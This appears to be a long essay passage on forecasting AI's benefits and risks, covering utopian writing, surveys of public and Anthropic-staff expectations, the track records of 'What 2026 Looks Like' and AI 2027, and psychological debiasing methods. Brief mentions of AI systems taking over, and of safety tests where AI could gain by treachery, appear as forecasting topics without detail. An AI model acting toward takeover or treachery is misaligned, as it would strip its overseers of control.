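
### Writing a good future in detail

Dario Amodei tried to be specific about AI's benefits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI's effects could be, and that writers who describe good futures often use a science-fiction tone that makes readers take them less seriously. He therefore described AI systems that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and run as millions of copies, and asked what they could achieve in the five to ten years after their arrival.

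His central prediction was that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. That might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's disease. He also discussed what would slow down even a very intelligent AI. Experiments on cells and animals take time, useful data may not exist, and laws and habits limit what people will accept. A reader who had never considered why AI could speed up biology tenfold but not a thousandfold would learn something from the essay, so raising their estimate of AI's benefits after reading it wouldn't necessarily be a bias.

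The medical part of the essay also avoids the usual faults of utopias. It mostly removes diseases and leaves readers to imagine the rest of their lives as they like. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky recommended something similar as the most conservative kind of utopia, a world just like today's but without cancer. Few people would object to it or struggle to picture it. In his survey, the statements "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" each scored at least 4.5 out of 5, although no description of a complete world reached 4. Amodei was more tentative about work and meaning, where a writer has to say what people would do instead.

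Precise claims are easier for critics to check. In September 2026, after Anthropic published scenarios for the economy, some with very fast growth, Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported an objection from the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas. They had calculated that "10 times richer in 15 years" meant growth of 16.6% a year, and they dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Rich countries have typically grown by about 2% a year, which would make them only about 1.35 times richer after 15 years. The objection would not have applied to the claim "AI will make everyone better off", because it doesn't specify a rate.

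A precise forecast of AI's benefits is easier to correct than a vague one. That doesn't make it a worse forecast, and it helps anyone who wants to know whether the forecast is true. But someone who decides that tenfold growth is impossible may lower their estimate of every benefit, although AI could make people much richer without making them ten times richer. Readers can make the same mistake with a list of predicted benefits, since the whole list can be improbable even if AI is likely to do a great deal of good.

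In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, launched a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. It invited teams from the public to describe in detail a good future set in 2045. Their worlds had to include AI with humanlike general ability that had existed for at least five years, and couldn't include a major war or global catastrophe. Each team wrote a year-by-year timeline to 2045, which made them think about how a good outcome might come about, and short stories about a day in someone's life, which made them picture living in that future.

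Having many teams also made the exercise less dependent on one author's taste. But every team had to assume a good outcome before it started writing. If Derek Koehler was right that assuming an outcome makes people interpret the evidence in its favour, the exercise would have raised the entrants' own estimates of how likely a good outcome was, however good their timelines were. A careful entry can show that a path to a good future has no obvious contradiction, but not how likely the world is to take it.

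Anthropic argued that public debate lacked a vision of AI going well that was based on what people want. It invited everyone with an account for its Claude model to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. One of them, a lawyer in Israel, used AI to save time on contracts and worried about losing the ability to read without it. Cave and Dihal's pairing of ease with obsolescence therefore seems to occur outside fiction too. The participants were all Claude users who had agreed to an interview, so their hopes may not be typical.

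### From feelings to estimates

Utopian thinking can affect people without changing their forecasts, since someone can campaign for a better society while thinking it unlikely. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues reported that people prompted to think about an ideal society became more willing to criticise their own society and to try to change it. The effect seemed to depend on comparing the ideal with the present. The researchers did not measure how likely people thought the ideal society was.

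*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, which Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, gives more reason to expect an effect on estimates. They proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits partly from a single feeling about whether it is good or bad. In one experiment, people read texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each dealing only with benefits or only with risks. Texts that made a technology's benefits look larger tended to lower people's ratings of its risks, and texts that made the risks look larger tended to lower their ratings of its benefits. In another experiment, people linked low risk with high benefit more strongly when they were under time pressure and had less chance to analyse.

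If people judge AI the same way, reading *Machines of Loving Grace* would lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and watching a film about killer robots would lower their estimates of the chance that AI leads to cures. The shortage of appealing depictions of good futures would then make benefits seem less likely and leave nothing to offset the fear of disaster. But Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate how risky and how beneficial each technology was, not to estimate probabilities. A person can rate a technology as riskier because they now find the same outcome more upsetting, without thinking it more likely.

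Surveys about AI only partly fit this pattern. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults whether AI would lead to various outcomes, and 1,026 answered in 2024. They then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar answers.

| Share of each group expecting AI to lead to | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
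|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 11% | 65% | not given |

The optimists and ambivalents differ roughly as Finucane and colleagues would predict, since the group that expected more harm also expected less improvement in living standards. Yet 81% of the ambivalents expected medical breakthroughs, and most of them also expected uncontrollable machines. The sceptics expected few benefits and, apart from damage to democracy, few harms. These patterns suggest that thinking AI is good raises expected benefits and lowers expected harms, while thinking AI is powerful raises both. Some contrast between the groups is inevitable because the method is designed to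 find it, and although the answers can be used to identify groups, they don't show what changed people's minds.

People's feelings about AI also differ from their expectations of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 9% of American adults were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52% were more concerned than excited. These figures had hardly changed in a year. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an overall score of 42 out of 100 for sentiment about AI, which counts as negative, in an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults. The same people expected AI to speed up economic growth. Negative feelings evidently don't stop people from expecting a large benefit, so surveys of mood are poor evidence that people underestimate the benefits.

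### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

People who build AI expect far more from it than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions in August. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

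The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about where it was heading, which people have to imagine. Staff use the newest systems every day and have watched them improve, so they may find it easier to picture a machine making a great discovery. They may also have better evidence, since the improvements they have seen are information about future ones. The survey can't separate these two explanations. The researchers, too, attributed the gap to different experiences of AI's abilities.

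Other differences could account for some of it. People who expect little of AI are unlikely to apply for a job at an AI company, and those who work there may do well financially if it succeeds. A Korean-language summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives details of the method that also matter. The 10,980 adults belonged to an online panel they had chosen to join. They could answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. The 1,334 staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. If 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know" about the discovery, counting them as not expecting it would lower the 39% figure to between 31% and 34%.

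When the same polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. The researchers also used an economic model to estimate the US growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Even the lower figure is far above the country's usual growth, so the public's answers hardly show a failure to imagine large benefits. Nobody had to state a growth rate, though, and many might have rejected 5.4% if the researchers had shown it to them.

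People who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among the staff and the public. It resembles the view of the Swedish ambivalents, who expected a powerful AI to bring both gains and losses. The link also suggests that learning to picture more capable AI might raise a forecaster's estimates of both benefits and dangers.

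Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar gap between AI experts in general and the American public. Among the experts, 84% were positive about AI's effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 73% and 23% for jobs. Experts may know of benefits that the public hasn't heard of, but they also tend to have jobs that AI has made more valuable, which may influence their views on employment.

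### Benefits that are easy to picture

Some good outcomes are easy to picture. Most people know someone who has had cancer, so they can imagine a cure without having to imagine a redesigned society. In the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes for AI, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three. The most common fears were just as familiar, with 64% worried about losing jobs to AI and 56% about becoming mentally dependent on it.

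The Swedish survey shows that such a benefit can seem likely as well as desirable. In it, 82.6% of respondents thought AI would lead to major medical breakthroughs, mostly within six to ten years. That is about twice as many as expected any of the harms. This figure would be hard to explain if a general difficulty in picturing good futures lowered people's estimates of every benefit. It fits the narrower claim that specific, familiar outcomes seem likely whether they are good or bad. It also fits the simpler explanation that AI was already helping with medical research in 2024, so people had good reason to expect more.

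Of the outcomes in the survey, the fewest respondents (28.4%) expected computers or robots to be able to do every kind of job as well as people. More (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Good-story bias would explain why people thought superintelligence more likely than machines that merely match humans, since films often feature uncontrollable machines but seldom show one that can do everybody's job. But the answers needn't be contradictory, because someone might think a machine could outwit every government and still do some jobs worse than people, such as plumbing or being a priest.

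The asymmetry between good and bad futures is therefore well supported for people's tastes and feelings. People rate descriptions of whole ideal worlds poorly, and more of them are worried about AI than excited by it. It is much less clear whether the asymmetry also lowers the probability people give to good outcomes. The closest evidence comes from studies of a climate film and of letters from 2050. The film's effects on judged likelihood went in opposite directions. The letters made a good future seem less likely to the parents who read them, but this result came from an unplanned analysis. None of these findings on likelihood is about AI.

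If ease of imagining has an effect, it is most likely to distort estimates of benefits that no single scene can show. Only 40.3% of the Swedes expected AI to bring a major improvement in living standards, less than half the share who expected medical breakthroughs. The gap might exist because living standards rise gradually, but people may also doubt that they would get a share of the gains. The Americans in Berkowitz's survey expected AI to make the economy grow without creating jobs, and someone who believes that can picture a richer country and still not expect to be better off.

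## How concrete AI scenarios and forecasts have turned out

It is too early to know whether AI will raise living standards, but some other AI forecasts can already be compared with what happened, which helps show whether people tend to expect too much or too little. If vivid stories make futures seem too likely, people who write detailed AI scenarios should have expected more than happened. If people underrate what they can't easily picture, forecasters asked about startling advances should have expected too little.

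### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about how AI might develop. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum user graded the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. Only two of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with five of the 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on guesses about the year before.

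The user graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. A less sympathetic grader might have marked more of the ambiguous predictions wrong.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in Clara Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had foreseen training runs costing more than $100 million, a fight between the United States and China over chips (though two years late), and language models that write notes to themselves before answering. He had also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which AI systems could gain by treachery, and then argue about what the results meant.

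His biggest error was about AI propaganda. In the story, propaganda and censorship grow until American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology by 2026. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He expected only hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly with chatbots by 2026, but said in the interview that the number was already in the billions.

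A propaganda war makes a better story than steady user growth, so these two errors fit the idea that people overrate dramatic developments and underrate gradual ones. But he also overestimated chip factories, which are hardly dramatic. He also isn't sure he was wrong about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

A smaller error shows more clearly how ease of imagining can mislead. Kokotajlo predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their users. AI systems could already learn games, so he only had to picture adding games to the training data. He hadn't considered that processing moving images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue, and said he should have done some rough calculations.

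### Why the AI Futures Project writes stories

Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he sees stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He thinks writing one can change an estimate in either direction. Someone who had dismissed a possibility may find that each step makes sense, while someone who had expected it may find plot holes they can't fix. Writing can also raise new questions. He says he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their feelings, and how companies would respond, when he reached that part of the 2021 story.

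Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues gave similar reasons in *AI 2027* (2025). They found that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and wanted to make predictions that people could check years later. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material in a more engaging style, so some of the scenario's vividness comes from its prose rather than its forecasts.

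AI 2027 called its own task impossible, and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go if it started in 2027. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not its median, which was later. The two can easily differ. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 48% later or never. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

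The scenario therefore showed faster progress than its authors expected. If real progress turned out somewhat slower, that wouldn't show that writing the story had inflated their estimates, though the story might still have inflated readers' estimates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) suggested that the scenario spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous.

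### *AI 2027* compared with 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing overall at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In July, they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

The overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged within each category before combining the categories. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. Some of the individual results were:

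| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project judged most of its predictions without numbers to be on pace. For instance, AI agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to find wide use outside specialist work such as coding. Some of these predictions were easy, and the team admitted that one passage, about companies writing documents to guide their models' behavior, was already true when published.

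The blog Second Thoughts read the grades less favourably, pointing out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are only indirectly related to what AI can do in practice. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the team had predicted by that point, and the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project attributed the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, when the scenario began.

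The scenario overshot on most measures in 2025, as one would expect if detailed stories inflate estimates. But people who hadn't written a story made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* introduces the results of a public survey of forecasts for the year. According to the AI Futures Project's account, respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%, and about half the revenue that leading AI companies actually earned. The respondents may have shared some of the team's assumptions, since Lifland co-founded the group that ran the survey. Still, the story doesn't seem necessary to explain why the scenario was too optimistic about bug-fixing.

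### The model behind the date

Kokotajlo and colleagues supported the 2027 date with a mathematical model, which titotal examined in June 2025. Part of the model extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from METR, which tests what AI can do. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon had been doubling every few months, and one version of the model assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

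If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that even if AI began with a horizon of a nanosecond, the curve would still reach the level of the best human programmers before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting point in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for superhuman coding was 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. titotal thought the team had given little reason to choose this curve over the many others that fit the past data.

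The team's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, defended the use of a curve that reaches infinity. It argued that a system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is possible, the horizon must grow faster than steady doubling allows. But the team accepted that the model had errors, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections moved one version's median date for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. titotal's corrections accounted for about nine months of the delay.

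The team also admitted that they hadn't tested how well the model reproduced past progress before publishing it. People may check a calculation less carefully when it agrees with a story they already believe, though mistakes like these also occur in work that doesn't involve a story. One error also affected the grading. METR's measurements in early 2026 were at 66% of the pace on the graph the team originally published, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027.

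### Forecasts made without a story

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related developments. When it published its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute could score 38 of them. AI progress on four benchmarks had been faster than the forecasters expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

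| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to treat them as something like one large surprise than as four.

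It's hard to say whether a failure of imagination caused the surprise. A machine winning a gold medal is easy to picture, since people already knew the competition and what winning it meant, but few people in 2022 could have described how a language model would do it. The forecasters may have found it hard to imagine how this would happen, or they may have assumed that progress would continue at its earlier speed.

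A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's example of the second kind of mistake. An earlier forecast of when advanced AI would arrive used past data to assume that better algorithms would make computing 30% more effective each year. The real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies effectiveness by less than four, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Someone could make that error even with a clear picture of where AI was heading.

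Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that test questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. The forecasters may therefore have been less wrong about AI's abilities than about its scores. Leaked questions can't explain the Olympiad result, because the competition sets new problems every year.

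The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert thought 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Experts may find advances in their own fields easier to picture, but that would lead them to expect more progress whether or not the advances came.

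Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explained that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Picturing change would have made forecasts less accurate on those questions and more accurate on the AI ones.

### Dates that moved in 2026

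The tournament forecasters weren't the only ones surprised. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, about double the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

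The panel still expected AGI to be a long way off. The institute defined it as commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it existed. Assuming this happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

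Members of the AI Futures Project gave much earlier dates and revised them several times. They lengthened their timelines during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

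A much larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

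In nine months, the speed-up of AI research went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. The people who wrote the most famous story of fast AI progress had come to underestimate its speed. If the new forecast is right, the faulty model's original date of August 2027 will also be more accurate than the corrected date of November 2029, even though the corrections were sound.

The November forecast could still be wrong. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end reality would not be far ahead of expectations. Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with confidence why their model had failed. Others changed their forecasts at about the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence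 by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Many of those who changed their minds were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The gap between these forecasts and the institute's comes partly from differences in timing and in what was predicted, so it doesn't show that one group has a better imagination. The panel answered in April and May, before the METR report. Its members predicted when a product would be on sale at a reasonable price and when most of the panel would recognise it as AGI, while the AI Futures Project predicted what a company would have internally. These differences probably don't account for twenty years of the gap.

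Forecasts have sometimes moved later. When Grace and colleagues repeated questions about 18 tasks from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the expected dates for 15 of the tasks had moved later.

### Famous scenarios and unforgotten hits

A stronger test would need many scenarios, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The well-known ones are a biased sample. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 story might take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the four years that followed. People still discuss the story largely because it did well. If 100 people had written AI scenarios in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing that well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Nobody knows how many people wrote one, or how accurate the forgotten ones were.

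Other published forecasts have had mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely downloadable models would fade, was not one of the essay's more dramatic claims.

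These results also concern AI's abilities and business, and none of them is a catastrophe. A forecaster could expect AI to win a gold medal later than it did and still be right that it won't kill everyone. In the institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress gives them reason to expect more capable AI sooner, and perhaps to worry more, but it doesn't show how much they should raise their estimate of extinction risk.

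The record shows that an AI forecast can be concrete and sound like science fiction without being too high. The 2021 story fit that description, and more than half its predictions for the next three years came true. People with excellent forecasting records thought the Olympiad medal was very unlikely, and it happened on time. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that people often call a forecast extraordinary without working through the reasons for it, and said that economists who applied the same standard two hundred years ago would have rejected most of what followed. Collier answered that at almost any time in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

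Both points are fair, but neither helps identify the weak steps in a particular forecast. Kokotajlo himself thinks that *AI 2027* describes more technological transitions than his 2021 story did, so the success of the 2021 story is only limited evidence for *AI 2027*. A critic who finds the ending of *AI 2027* far-fetched still has to show where the reasoning that leads to it fails, as titotal tried to do with the growth curve.

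## Methods forecasters can use to correct for ease of imagining

Warning people about a bias rarely corrects it. Hirt and Markman describe a 1984 experiment in which telling people to be unbiased didn't help, but telling them to consider other possibilities did. Correcting for ease of imagining therefore requires a procedure, and most of the procedures psychologists have tested involve imagining a different scenario.

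### Explaining a rival outcome

In 1993, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans information about all seven teams in a division. Most then explained how one team, the Montreal Expos, might have won it. Some of them also explained how another team might have won. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
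| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised fans' estimate of its likelihood by 23 points. Also explaining a plausible rival's win removed most or all of the rise, but explaining a win by the Marlins, a first-season team that fans expected to finish last, barely reduced it. Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win also moved the Philadelphia Phillies from about third to second in their predicted rankings, though nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Hirt and Markman concluded that working through one plausible alternative prompts people to think of others.

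The second explanation only undid the effect of the first. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, but they ranked the Phillies at least as highly. If they gave the Phillies 46% too, that left only 8% for the other five teams. Just asking about the Expos may have drawn too much attention to them, and explaining a rival's win didn't correct that.

In another of their experiments, students explained a win by one of two school football teams. Those who then explained a different kind of win by the same team, such as a narrow victory instead of a crushing one, no longer favoured it more than students who had explained nothing. This is surprising because support theory suggests that describing two ways for a team to win should make its win seem more likely. Hirt and Markman think the second task makes people realise that the result is hard to predict. Writing a second, different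 AI takeover story might therefore make a forecaster less sure that a takeover will happen.

Explaining an alternative outcome can backfire if the alternative is too weak. In *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (2004), Hirt, Kardes and Markman had students explain how Portland might win its basketball division. Also explaining a win by the Lakers, a strong team, lowered students' estimates for Portland, but explaining a win by the Clippers, a consistently awful team, raised them above those of students who had explained only Portland's win. Someone worried about AI who explains a good future they find ridiculous might likewise become surer of catastrophe, and a sceptic who explains a takeover they find absurd might become surer that it can't happen. Both would do better to explain the opposing outcome they find most plausible.

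Imagining an alternative outcome can also strengthen belief in the original one by suggesting a reason for it. Markman and Dyczewski give the example of a sports fan who thinks the team would have won if a player hadn't been injured. The thought makes the loss seem inevitable, given the injury. Similarly, a forecaster who imagines how catastrophe could be avoided, and decides that only a strong treaty could prevent it, will become more certain of catastrophe if they don't expect a treaty.

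### How many alternatives to list

Psychologists sometimes advise people to stop at a few alternatives, in case struggling to think of more convinces them that there aren't any. The main evidence is work by Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz. In the second experiment of their paper with Stocker, *When Debiasing Backfires*, students who knew who had won a nineteenth-century war put the chance of that result at 58%. Students who first listed two ways the war could have ended differently said 54%, and students who had to list ten said 68%. The drop from 58% to 54% could easily be due to chance, so listing two alternatives didn't clearly help.

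In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz asked students to rate their chance of success on an exam four weeks away. Some students first listed ways they might succeed or fail. Those who listed nothing rated their chance at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Listing twelve ways to succeed lowered this to 7.0, about the same as listing three ways to fail (6.9).

These results are hard to trust. Sanna left his post in 2012 after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn found "odd statistical patterns" in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). In Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined nine ease-of-retrieval results from Sanna's unretracted articles, including the war experiments. All nine effects were larger than one standard deviation. There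 was about a 1 in 25,000 chance that they would be so much larger than other researchers' effects by luck alone.

Schwarz replied that he had no reason to think the patterns wouldn't replicate, though he hadn't been present when Sanna ran the experiments. He argued that the effect's size should vary by topic, and that people know little about the events in these studies. People also know little about AI catastrophe, so his argument would apply there too. Schimmack offered to bet $1,000 that a replication would fail.

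Some evidence comes from researchers other than Sanna. Hirt and colleagues asked students to name either two or eight rivals to the favourite in a football championship or a contest for the best television comedy. Students who didn't mind ambiguity gave the favourite a higher chance after naming eight rivals than after naming two. They also gave Portland a higher chance in the unrelated basketball question. Students who liked order and predictability gave the favourite a lower chance after naming eight, and their estimates for Portland didn't reliably change. A long list therefore seems to help some people and mislead others, but each group had only about 28 students.

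Forecasters could reasonably stop listing alternatives once new ones no longer seem plausible. People who have to find twelve will probably finish with weak ones, and a weak alternative backfired in the basketball study. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, also by Sanna and Schwarz, reported that long lists did no harm when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Even without that study, a forecaster who runs out of routes to catastrophe, or to a good future, should consider whether they know enough about the subject.

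### Giving both sides equal detail

Support theory also suggests a way to correct for a one-sided list. In the earlier example, naming four kinds of AI catastrophe raised its support from 1 to 1.8, against 9 for no catastrophe, and so raised the estimate from 10% to about 17%. Suppose someone also names four ways of avoiding one, such as safety methods that work, effective regulation, slow progress, and AI systems that never try to gain power. If this multiplies the support for "no AI catastrophe" by 1.8 as well, to 16.2, the estimate returns to where it started:

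1.8 / (1.8 + 16.2) = 10%

Naming only the ways of avoiding catastrophe would lower the estimate to 1 / (1 + 16.2), or about 6%.

Lists of equal length may not raise support for both sides by the same factor. The forecaster may already have thought of most of the ways to avoid catastrophe. If naming them multiplied support for avoiding catastrophe by only 1.3, the estimate would be about 13%. Weak examples can also lower support for the side they are meant to help. If one of the routes is new to the forecaster and convincing, their estimate should change, so returning to 10% isn't always right.

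This method follows from the theory. The experiments on explaining rival outcomes are the closest thing to a test of it, but they didn't control how much people wrote about each outcome.

### The number of categories

The number of categories in a question can also change an estimate. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, called this partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

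A simple formula shows how this could work:

estimate = w × (share of categories) + (1 − w) × (own view)

Here w is the weight given to equal shares across the listed categories. Suppose a forecaster's own view is that catastrophe has a 4% chance, and w is 0.2. If the categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 13%. If catastrophe is one of five categories, the estimate is about 7%. If the list has four kinds of catastrophe and one category for everything else, the estimates for the four kinds add up to about 19%.

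People's tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed options might help explain why researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave the worst outcomes lower average probabilities when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities. It could also partly explain why people neglected the causes missing from a diagram of reasons a car wouldn't start. Removing three of the diagram's seven branches raised an equal share for each branch only from 14% to 25%, an increase much smaller than the probability of the missing causes.

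The wording of a question can suggest categories without listing them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication project, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day may think of two possibilities, hotter or not, and start from a probability near one half, while someone asked which day will be hottest may start near one seventh.

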